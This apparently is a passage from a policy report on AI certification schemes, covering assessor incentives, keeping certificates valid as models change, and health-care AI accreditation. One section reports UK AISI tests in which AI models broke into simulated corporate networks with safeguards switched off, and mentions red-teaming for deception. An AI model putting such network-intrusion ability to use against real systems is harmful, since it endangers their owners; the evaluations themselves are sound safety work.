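Cihon and colleagues describe several ways criteria can fail to serve their purpose. A scheme may prescribe the same solution everywhere, such as requiring a particular training dataset even after better data becomes available. It may solve one problem but worsen another, for example if requiring higher accuracy leads companies to use much more computing power and energy. Rigid rules can also stop a company from trying a better idea that nobody had thought of when the criteria were written.

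Management-system certificates are especially prone to means-ends decoupling, because the holder sets many of its own targets. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, requires a company to adopt a policy, set objectives, measure its progress and correct problems, but it does not limit pollution. The standard has existed since 1996, so researchers have had time to study whether holders pollute less.

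*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies, selected for quality from 2,796 papers. It found that their results were often contradictory and that the literature as a whole was too optimistic. Many studies asked managers whether certification had helped, and managers who have just spent a lot of money on a certificate have a reason to say it did.

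*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) leaves out surveys of that kind and lists 16 earlier studies that measured pollution or energy use. Eight found that certification went with better results, six found no significant difference, one had mixed results, and one found that certification reduced energy efficiency. Four of the six that found no significant difference were simple comparisons of 72 to 126 plants or firms each, which could easily miss a modest benefit, but another of the six covered 7,899 American factories.

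One of the more careful small studies, the Swedish paper *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, followed 66 firms with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. It accounted for how fast the firms were improving before they adopted the system, since cleaner firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. It found no significant difference between the two groups in any of six environmental areas.

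*Greener standards, cleaner production?* also reports new results for 512 multinational companies between 2013 and 2022. Companies that certified more of their sites used less energy for the same output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and relied more on renewable sources. Emissions from their remaining fossil fuels did not improve. The analysis accounts for each company's past performance and for lasting differences between companies, but it can't fully rule out that new, greener management brought about both the certificates and the improvements.

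Together, the studies suggest that certification has a modest benefit on average, but that many certificate holders see none. They rarely show why. If a certified factory pollutes as much as before, it may be ignoring its own procedures (symbol-substance decoupling) or following procedures whose targets are too weak (means-ends decoupling). To tell which, a researcher would have to inspect the factory as well as measure its emissions.

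ISO 9001, the equivalent for quality management, seems to be good for the companies that hold it. In a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared those that adopted it with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. An earlier version of the paper adds that sales, employment and payroll grew faster at the adopters that survived. But these figures do not show whether the products were better, and well-run companies may have been more likely to adopt the standard.

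Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 that asks whether its holders' AI systems cause less harm.

### Should the seller or the buyer pay?

The Gujarat trial is a strong argument against letting companies hire their own assessors. But *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) concludes from a mathematical model that buyers learn more when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do.

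In the earlier example of essay-marking programs, a good program is worth £10,000 to a school and costs £7,000 to make. A bad one is worth £2,000 and, for simplicity, costs nothing to make. Half of all programs are bad, and only the companies know which.

If companies buy their own certification, a company with a good program will pay any fee up to £3,000, its profit on a £10,000 sale. A company with a bad program won't pay, because the certifier would reveal that the program is bad. Schools can then infer that any program without a certificate is bad, so they learn the quality of every program even though the certifier examines only the good ones.

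If schools buy certification instead, they can't infer anything about a program from a missing certificate, which only means that no school has paid for a check. Suppose that good programs sell for £8,000 and a check costs £1,000. A school that pays £8,000 for a bad program loses £6,000, so a check is worthwhile only if more than one in six programs at that price are bad. If schools checked every program, no company would ask £8,000 for a bad one and the checks would waste money, but if schools then stopped checking, every company would ask £8,000, even for a bad program.

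With these figures, the market settles where a fifth of the companies with bad programs ask £8,000 and schools check three-quarters of the programs at that price, so some schools still buy a bad one. The certifier also has a reason to keep schools uncertain, since they buy the most checks when they are least sure. In the model, it sets the fee that leaves the market as opaque as possible.

The model and the trial reach different conclusions because they start from different conditions.

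| | Stahl and Strausz's model, when sellers pay | Gujarat's existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assessor honest? | Always, by assumption | Often not |
| Can the company shop around? | No, there is only one certifier | Yes, dozens of audit firms compete |
| Is assessment voluntary? | Yes, so not applying is informative | No, eligible plants must submit an audit |
| Does the assessor gain from a good result? | No | Yes, plants can hire someone more lenient next time |

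The model's most important assumption is that certification is honest. Stahl and Strausz regard bribery and manipulation as a primary concern in certification, but deliberately leave them out of the model. If certification is dishonest, companies with bad products may be the keenest applicants, as they apparently were at TRUSTe, and the lack of a certificate may no longer be a bad sign.

A scheme could use both findings by letting companies decide whether to apply but not who assesses them. A company that applied would pay a standard fee into a common fund, and the scheme owner would pick the assessor and pay it from the fund. Schools would still learn something from a company's failure to apply, and the assessor would have no reason to please the company. Neither study tested this arrangement. The researchers raised the money for the central fund in Gujarat, so the trial does not show how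 companies would react to paying for an assessor they could not choose.

As an exception, Stahl and Strausz allow that letting buyers commission certification may be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below its cost. A government that wanted to protect schools could therefore pay for some checks and let schools request them.

### Remedies that follow from the evidence

Random assignment and pooled fees make a lenient report less profitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor will lose £50,000 in future business if it fails a company's essay-marking program. The scheme owner rechecks one assessment in five and detects every false pass it rechecks. The penalty must then exceed £250,000 to make a false pass unprofitable, because the assessor has only a one-in-five chance of paying it. If the scheme owner instead assigns assessors at random for a fixed fee, the company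 has no future business to withdraw, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter a false pass.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes in Gujarat depended on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay and a bribe as well. Rechecks would be weak if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. Regulators who copy only the cheapest change should not expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

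Repeat checks also need to be hard to prepare for. Stahl and Strausz mention the German consumer tester Stiftung Warentest, which used to order products from manufacturers. It now buys them in shops, because it discovered that some manufacturers had manipulated the products they sent. Buying PIP's products in shops would not have exposed its silicone without a laboratory test, or its invoices without a visit, so the method has to suit the likely fraud.

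Whether assessors should pay compensation for mistakes is more contested. Edelman favoured making them liable for their worst errors, since a certifier earns a fee when it approves a site and bears little of the harm if it is wrong. But liability can be an uncertain remedy. In the PIP case, German courts cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts found it negligent over the same implants, which allowed thousands of women to claim compensation.

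Langenbucher opposes strict liability, under which an AI assessor would have to pay even if it had been careful. Nobody has settled what "fairness" or "explainability" requires, so an assessor could not predict which certificates a court would later find wrong. Insurance would be expensive, and cautious assessors might demand pointless extra work. These objections are weaker if an assessor is liable only for skipping a check that the scheme clearly requires, because a court can decide whether somebody ran the test on 2,000 essays without having to define fairness.

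There is less direct evidence for public registers. TRUSTe published reports on complaints, but Edelman found that it had not updated the list of reports between June 2004 and spring 2006, when a draft of Edelman's study was circulating. Edelman suggested that regulators collect and publish the complaints themselves. If a register also showed refusals and withdrawals, an assessor that never refuses anyone would stand out.

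Finally, a scheme has to withdraw certificates from holders that no longer deserve them. Honest audits probably reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants knew that the regulator sometimes cut off their electricity. A certifier loses a customer each time it withdraws a certificate, so the scheme owner should be able to withdraw one without the certifier's consent.

### Do today's AI certifiers use these remedies?

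AI schemes have adopted some of the checks but mostly kept the old way of choosing and paying assessors. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves, according to Langenbucher. The main exception is certain biometric systems, such as some facial recognition, if the company has not fully applied official standards or none exist. The company must then use a "notified body", a government-approved assessor, but it can normally choose which one. Police and immigration authorities can't choose, because a public supervisor assesses their systems.

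A notified body must be independent of the company, must not have helped design the system, and must have liability insurance. The Act does not make clear whether the insurance has to cover harm to the public or only claims by the company, though Langenbucher thinks the second is more likely. The new EU rules on product liability do not treat certifiers as manufacturers, so an injured person would usually have to rely on national law, as PIP's patients did.

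Langenbucher also warns that new AI audit firms have little reputation to lose, so they may find it rational to win customers with generous verdicts. Established accounting firms have more to lose, but may want to sell consulting to the same clients. Langenbucher proposes making assessors publish their methods and overall standards, and regulating their independence before they start work.

None of the voluntary schemes described earlier, from IEEE, the Alliance for Audited Media, DEKRA and Malta's regulator, seems to assign assessors at random or pay them from a common fund. IEEE at least uses a separate certifier, so a second person can object, but the Alliance for Audited Media partly judges the results of its own advice.

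The secret repeat checks suggested in the ISO/IEC draft would be easier to adopt. For many AI products, they would cost much less than they did in Gujarat, where engineers had to travel to each plant. For example, an association of examination boards could run a fifth of newly certified programs on its own unpublished essays.

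## How can a certificate stay true when the AI keeps changing?

A certificate for an AI system stays true only while the system, its users and the threats it faces resemble what the assessor examined. A scheme owner can't prevent these from changing, but it can decide beforehand which changes need a full reassessment, which need a quick test and which need nothing. It can also set an expiry date for its criteria.

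### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example for an essay-marking program | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates or retrains the system | The company retrains the program on this year's essays | The supplier |
| Another company replaces the model underneath | The developer of the language model releases a new version under the same name | The model's developer |
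| The setting or the users change | A school uses a program certified for ages 14 to 16 with 11-year-olds, or pupils learn which phrases earn marks | The school, if anyone |
| New attacks or capabilities overtake the criteria | New AI tools can break into the server that stores the essays | Attackers and security researchers |

An update or a model swap can make the certificate false, because the program may no longer meet the criteria. If a school uses the program with younger pupils, the certificate is still accurate for ages 14 to 16 but is of little use to that school. If new hacking tools make the security criteria outdated, the program can meet every one of them and still be unsafe, an example of means-ends decoupling.

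Model swaps are easy to miss when the new version keeps the old name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through one network completely in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version with the same name did so in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be chance, but the newer version also got through an industrial network that the earlier one had failed to complete. A certificate that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions.

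### How fast a certificate can go out of date

Suppose a supplier updates its essay-marking program every month, and each update has a 5% chance of making the program fail at least one criterion. The chance that the program still complies after n updates is 0.95ⁿ. That is 86% after three months, 54% after a year and 16% after three years.

The 5% is invented. The calculation assumes that the program met all the criteria at the start, that every update is equally risky whatever happened before, and that nothing else changes. It also assumes that nobody notices or fixes a failure to meet a criterion, and that no later update fixes it by accident.

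Suppliers differ in risk, which changes the result. If half of them have a 1% risk per update and the other half 9%, the average risk is still 5%, but about 37% of the programs comply after three years instead of 16%, nearly all of them from the lower-risk suppliers. This higher share is of little help to a buyer who can't tell the two groups apart, so a scheme owner should publish how often each supplier's updates have failed a test.

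The next table compares ways of checking, again with a 5% risk for everyone. It assumes that periodic checks find every fault and that the supplier repairs each one at once.

| What the scheme does | Share of months in which the program complies |
|---|---|
| Nothing after the first assessment, for three years | 44% |
| Checks once a year | 73% |
| Checks every three months | 90% |
| Tests every update before release and stops nine bad ones in ten, with no later checks for three years | 91% |
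| Does the same and also checks once a year | 97% |

Testing updates before release works about as well here as checking four times a year, even though the test misses a tenth of the bad updates. It also spares pupils weeks of wrong marks before the next check. But it catches only changes that the supplier makes or knows about.

### When new capabilities overtake the test

AISI's test networks show how quickly a technical criterion can become outdated. The smallest, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

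AISI then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models from the AI company OpenAI had broken into it in every completed run. The newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

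AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. The result still shows that a test can stop being difficult in less time than it took to build. Zero Energy remained useful for comparing models, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

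Suppose that in March 2026 an association of examination boards had required suppliers' servers to be at least as well defended as The Last Ones, because no model had yet beaten it. By December the requirement would have been worthless, but a supplier that met it in March and changed nothing would still have met it.

Scheme owners can't easily allow for such progress in advance. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then in February 2026 put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the projections. Over a three-year certificate, the tasks would become about 23 times as long at the earlier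 rate and about 200 times as long at the later one.

### Certificates tied to a version

A scheme should at least name exactly what the assessor tested, including the underlying model and the settings. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns buyers that if an audit report refers only to "the agent", without naming its tools, model versions and data flows, the certificate probably won't cover the product they use.

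The supplier may need help from the company that makes the model. Their contract could guarantee a fixed version and several months' notice before the company withdraws it. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the assessor can't compare digital fingerprints, but can submit the same few hundred essays every week and look for a shift in the marks.

If an assessment takes two months and the supplier updates the program every month, each certificate is out of date on the day it is issued. Version numbers alone don't solve this, so the scheme also needs a rule for which updates matter.

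### When does a change need a new assessment?

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user. High-risk systems include programs that evaluate what pupils have learned. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

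Adding a feature to the essay marker that recommends which pupils should leave the academic track would probably count, because it changes the purpose, but changing the colour of the buttons would not. If a school adds such a feature itself, it can take on the legal duties of a provider.

An unplanned change of language model is harder to classify. It will alter some marks, but the Act gives no figure for how large the effect on compliance must be to require a new assessment. The supplier of an essay marker normally makes the first judgement itself, and a new assessment costs it money. A sector-wide scheme could remove much of the doubt by setting numerical thresholds. For example, it could require a reassessment if more than 2% of marks on a fixed set of essays move by a grade or more, or if any group's average mark moves by a fifth of a grade.

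The Act has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This allows frequent retraining, but a provider might describe its plans so broadly that they cover almost anything. An assessor should reject a plan as vague as "we may replace the model with a better one".

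Certificates from notified bodies also expire, after at most five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and at most four years for the other high-risk uses listed in the Act. A notified body can extend a certificate after reassessing the system, and can suspend or withdraw it earlier. In the worked example, a program would have about a 9% chance of still complying after four years, so the time limit can't be the main protection. The limit doesn't apply to most essay-marking programs, because their suppliers assess themselves and receive no certificate.

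### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of the same idea. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

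- A description of the modifications lists each planned change. The FDA advises keeping the list short and specific enough to test.
- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

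An essay-marking company could write a plan to retrain its program every month on newly marked essays. Each version would have to meet the 95% minimum on the 2,000-essay test from the first example. The company would tell schools about each update and keep the old version ready in case something went wrong.

Such a plan has two weak points, one of which is gradual decline. If each version may be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, a program updated 12 times in a year could lose 6 points without ever failing a comparison. Each new version should therefore be compared with the one the assessor originally approved. American law contains a similar safeguard. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a device is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes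 under that plan.

Repeated attempts are the other problem. A version that is right on only 94% of essays has about a 3% chance of scoring 95% or more on a sample of 2,000. If the company can try 20 such versions, each on fresh essays, the chance that at least one passes by luck is almost half. If the same essays are reused, the company can gradually tune the program to them. The plan should limit the number of attempts, and the scheme owner should hold the essays.

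Nobody seems to have published how often updates made under the FDA's plans fail the tests in those plans. The failure rate would be useful to anyone who wants to copy the plans for an AI certification scheme.

### Certifying how a company makes updates

Car makers face the same problem because they now update the software in cars after selling them. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021 and applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, requires two approvals. An authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates, and that certificate is valid for up to three years. The vehicle type still needs its own approval.

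Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any feature the authority approved. If it might, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for new tests. The regulation provides for an identification number for all the software relevant to a particular approval. The number must change if the update leads to an extended or new approval, and inspectors can read it from the car. The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

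AI schemes could easily adopt a similar number. An AI essay marker could display a code for its version on every page of marks, and a teacher could look up the code in the scheme's register to see whether an assessor had tested that version.

Retraining could affect any mark, which makes both the sorting of updates and EUCC's patching rules less reliable for AI. The scheme should therefore require the supplier to run the full set of automated tests after every retraining, and not rely on the supplier's opinion of what has changed.

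### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

The FDA once went further and tried to replace much of its review of a company's products with approval of the company itself. In 2017 it chose nine companies from more than 100 volunteers for its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. They included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, a start-up that made apps to treat addiction.

The FDA planned to assess each developer on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A certified company could then sell some lower-risk software without prior review and get a shorter review for riskier software. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use. This would have avoided much of the repeated paperwork for software that changes every few weeks.

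The pilot ended in September 2022 with a report that found the approach impractical under existing law and concluded that a new one would need legislation. Congress had told the FDA to judge devices, and the agency could not judge companies instead. To stay within the law, it ran the pilot through its route for new types of device, which limited the number of products it could test. It also could not make participants supply more information than the law already required. Three US senators had questioned the FDA's legal authority as early as 2018.

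Pre-Cert therefore did not show whether good developers reliably make safe software. To find out, the FDA would have had to compare many products from highly rated and poorly rated developers, and it never had enough products to do so. A developer can also change or fail while people still use its products. Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, a little over six months after the final report, and a certificate for the company would not have helped anyone who still relied on its apps.

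The FDA's change plans and UN Regulation 156 avoid much of this difficulty because the product keeps its own approval. A company with good procedures can release updates faster, but it still has to produce test results for the product.

### Watching the system in use

Tests before release can't show whether schools have started using a program with younger pupils or whether pupils have learned to game it, so somebody has to monitor real use. Cihon and colleagues report that research on older certification schemes also favours continuous assessment over a single check, because it keeps the information in a certificate up to date.

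Suppose the criterion is that at least 95% of a program's marks are within one grade of a human examiner's, and teachers re-mark 400 randomly chosen essays a month to check. A program that just meets the criterion would get about 20 of them wrong by more than a grade. If the scheme investigates whenever the number reaches 29, such a program would set off a false alarm about once in three years. If a new version has fallen to 92%, the scheme has a 74% chance of catching the fault in the first month.

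A fault that affects only one group is much harder to detect. If 40 of the 400 essays come from second-language writers, and only their marks have become less accurate, the total number of wrong marks will barely change. A separate alarm for those 40 essays, set at 6 wrong marks to avoid frequent false alarms, would catch the fault in only about one month in ten. The scheme should therefore have teachers re-mark far more essays from small groups than a proportional sample would include.

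Without re-marking any essays, the supplier can track essay length, pupils' ages and how often teachers overrule the program. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to test the program again, though it doesn't prove that the program has broken a criterion. The assessor should receive the figures directly, because the supplier has a reason to overlook bad ones.

Schemes also need to reassess systems after incidents. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if somebody has died. They must also investigate, and they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until they have told the authorities. This restriction may slightly delay an urgent repair, but it preserves the evidence.

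Essay-marking programs rarely cause serious incidents, and their mistakes mostly go unnoticed, so serious incidents can't be the only trigger for a new test. An association could also order one after, say, ten upheld complaints about a program in a term. A fault in one product should also trigger tests of the other registered products that use the same model.

### Criteria with a revision date

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), is an attempt to keep the criteria themselves current. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. On the scheme's website, AIUC promises a formal update every quarter, according to the reference page *AIUC-1*.

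AIUC-1 also checks products more often than most schemes. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the criteria, describes quarterly "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and a yearly review of legal, operational and technical controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests at least every three months for problems such as bias, deception and dangerous advice.

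Three new editions of the criteria could come out between a company's yearly audits, so two valid certificates may be based on different requirements. Each certificate should state its edition. Zeltser notes that a certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test as well. That evidence is the most current information a school can get from the scheme.

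Frequent revision also gives a lot of power to whoever does it. AIUC writes the criteria, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The company that wants the certificate decides which agent to submit and picks its own auditor from those AIUC has approved. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit can choose them, as the evidence from Gujarat showed. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This is a real incentive, much like the one fire insurers had in 1894, but it applies only to harms that lead to claims, and a pupil with an unfairly low mark is unlikely to make one.

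Buyers will probably encounter the scheme more often, because AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint AI assurance certification with AIUC in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### Do governance criteria last longer than technical ones?

Cihon and colleagues propose that schemes emphasise criteria about people and institutions, which stay useful as technology changes, and revise their technical criteria. Their main example of a lasting criterion is ethics training for developers. They argue that nobody can predict the problems of future AI, but that people with good values and habits are more likely to handle them well. For the technical criteria, they suggest regular expert reviews, a research budget, and a sunset clause that closes the scheme if nobody updates it.

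The history of AISI's networks mostly supports them. A rule that "the company pays for an independent attack on its servers before each release and repairs what the attackers find" would have made as much sense in December 2026 as in March, while a rule that named a particular test network would not. However, to know whether its supplier's servers were safe in December, a school would have needed the result of an up-to-date test as well as the lasting rule.

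Governance criteria can also go out of date. A requirement that a developer review every change before release is sensible for monthly updates but impossible to meet for a program that adjusts itself after every essay. Cihon and colleagues give training as an example of a lasting criterion, but they also rate certificates for individuals as weak, partly because knowledge of fairness or safety methods is soon outdated, and suggest continuing education as a remedy. A training criterion therefore lasts only if the scheme keeps revising the course.

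Some governance criteria last because they are vague. A requirement that a company have a policy on bias, for example, will be as easy to meet in 2036 as it is now. The research on ISO 14001 suggests that such requirements bring modest benefits at best. A more useful lasting criterion would require the company to pass the current tests in a separate technical annex, which the scheme owner could replace without rewriting the other criteria.

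The sunset clause would also work better for the annex than for the whole scheme. If a committee missed its deadline and the scheme closed, buyers would lose every certificate, including the good ones. If only the annex expired, the scheme could stop issuing new certificates and mark the existing ones "tested under an old edition". Applicants would then press the committee to finish its work.

### How hard is it to assess a system again?

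All these remedies depend on assessors being able to keep up. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried out the AI Assessment Catalogue, published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, on a real system. An assessor using the catalogue works through the system's purpose and life cycle, then through questions on six kinds of risk.

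The system was the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation shown in New York in 2018. A webcam films a visitor watching a scene of a riot, and the software classifies the visitor's face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. That classification determines how the film continues. The model is tiny by modern standards, with 15,640 adjustable numbers, and its code is public.

Even so, the researchers could not certify it. They examined two of the six kinds of risk in detail. They judged the software reliable enough for its purpose, but it lacked full documentation and tests of how it performed in unusual conditions. It fell far short on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how to measure bias. The original developers had moved on, and although the lead developer answered questions, nobody remained to fill the gaps or fix the faults. The researchers also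 had to assume which version of the model the installation used.

They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use. Some questions were almost duplicates, and there was little guidance on how to answer them. The catalogue also deals only with documents, never directly with code. They did not report how many hours the work took, and an abandoned art project is harder to assess than a product whose maker wants a certificate. But if assessing two kinds of risk in a very small system takes this much work, no assessor could repeat the full assessment after every monthly update.

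Scheme owners who expect frequent changes should therefore write criteria that separate automated tests from human review. A computer can rerun the tests of accuracy, bias and security on every new version. An assessor needs to reread the documents and interview staff only once a year, or when the purpose, the underlying model or the team responsible changes. If the team disappears, as RIOT's did, the scheme owner should withdraw the certificate even if the last version passed every test, because nobody is left to fix new faults.

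## How is health care certifying its use of AI?

In the United States, the federal government reviews some medical AI products, while private bodies certify the organisations that make or use AI. The private certificates can show that a hospital has a plan for checking its AI tools, but none shows that a particular tool works on that hospital's patients.

### What the FDA reviews and what it leaves out

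The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and has authorised more than 1,200 such products. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes much other software from FDA review, including billing and scheduling programs and some tools that advise doctors and let them check the reasoning. A hospital can therefore use an FDA-authorised scan reader alongside an AI note-taker that no regulator has examined.

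A product can be authorised without a clinical study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 56% of them and stated that there was none for another 24%. The rules for generative AI are still open to debate. The American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) shows that hospitals were still trying to influence them in October 2026.

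The FDA also doesn't inspect how a hospital chooses, installs and monitors its AI. American hospitals are used to private inspectors. A hospital must pass either a state inspection or a review by an approved private accreditor before Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, will pay it. The new AI certificates are voluntary, and Medicare payments don't depend on them.

### The Joint Commission's certificate

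The Joint Commission, a non-profit, is one of the largest hospital accreditors in the United States. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The partners wanted their advice to reach more than 80% of American health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says the Joint Commission's credibility was the main attraction.

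The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI released their first guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, on 17 September 2025 (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

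The advice on monitoring is the most useful for keeping a certificate accurate. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should compare its outputs with known answers, and do so more often for tools that influence treatment than for those that help with paperwork. The vendor should tell the hospital about model updates that might require an unplanned check.

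But the guidance sets no minimum accuracy and no interval between checks, and it softens many recommendations with phrases such as "when possible". CHAI later turned the guidance into more detailed playbooks, with contributions from more than 100 health care organisations. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight subjects the playbooks cover, including how to manage outside suppliers.

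The Joint Commission launched its certificate days after the playbooks came out, in June 2026. The standards cover five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and validation of safety and effectiveness
- transparency, education and training

Reviewers may ask, for example, whether a hospital has a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). They also look at how the hospital trains staff and what it tells patients.

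Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any health care organisation may apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it. Other accounts are narrower, including 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*, which describes a programme for hospitals, critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones) and health systems. A nursing home may therefore want to check whether it is eligible before preparing an application.

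The scheme certifies hospitals rather than AI products. This makes sense because a large hospital may use dozens of tools, each of which changes several times a year, and the same tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Each hospital therefore needs someone to monitor its tools, and certification gives it a reason to appoint that person. The drawback is that two certified hospitals could use the same poor tool, even if one tested it carefully and the other only wrote a policy about testing.

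Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its release lists the subjects that the Joint Commission examined but doesn't name any AI tools or give any test results. The announcement came less than two months after the certification's launch, partly because the network was already well prepared. Its head of medical informatics said that it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The award is therefore weak evidence that certification changes what hospitals do.

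### URAC and the radiologists

URAC, a non-profit that accredits organisations from small pharmacies to large insurers, opened its AI programme before the Joint Commission did. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, says in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* that URAC saw no need for a programme while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, but changed its mind when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

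URAC accredits both developers and users of AI, who must meet common standards on matters such as privacy, contracts and staff. *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026) also lists separate requirements for each group. A developer must show how it tests a product before release, deals with drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or data change) and discloses the product's limits. A user must test and monitor AI in its own setting, verify that the tool suits its patients, and evaluate its management plan every year.

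URAC's review board decides on each application without seeing the applicant's name, which should stop a famous hospital from getting an easier review. URAC also doesn't sell consulting, so it doesn't judge the results of its own advice. An affiliate of the Joint Commission does sell consulting to hospitals.

URAC awarded its first three health care AI accreditations in August 2026, to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. Guidehealth was accredited as both a developer and a user, according to Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*. URAC's *Where innovation meets accountability in health care AI* states that accreditation affirms conformance with its "process and governance standards", so even a developer's accreditation does not certify a product. HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks* explains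 that reviewers look at how an organisation manages AI in daily work, whereas other assessments might examine the code in isolation.

The American College of Radiology announced the narrowest of the three programmes on 1 December 2026. The programme will accredit radiology facilities, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) says it will cover both FDA-regulated imaging AI and some unregulated applications, which closes part of the gap that the FDA leaves.

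The American College of Radiology has been working towards an AI accreditation programme since June 2024, when it introduced a less formal recognition called ARCH-AI. In 2026 it added a practice parameter, which sets out how radiologists should work with AI. The college's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* tells facilities to keep an inventory of every tool, including its version and intended use, and to run "local acceptance testing", which means trying a tool on the facility's own scans before relying on it. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reports that the college expects to retire ARCH-AI once full accreditation is running, and that the new programme will need enough qualified radiologists to act as reviewers.

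| | Joint Commission | URAC | American College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
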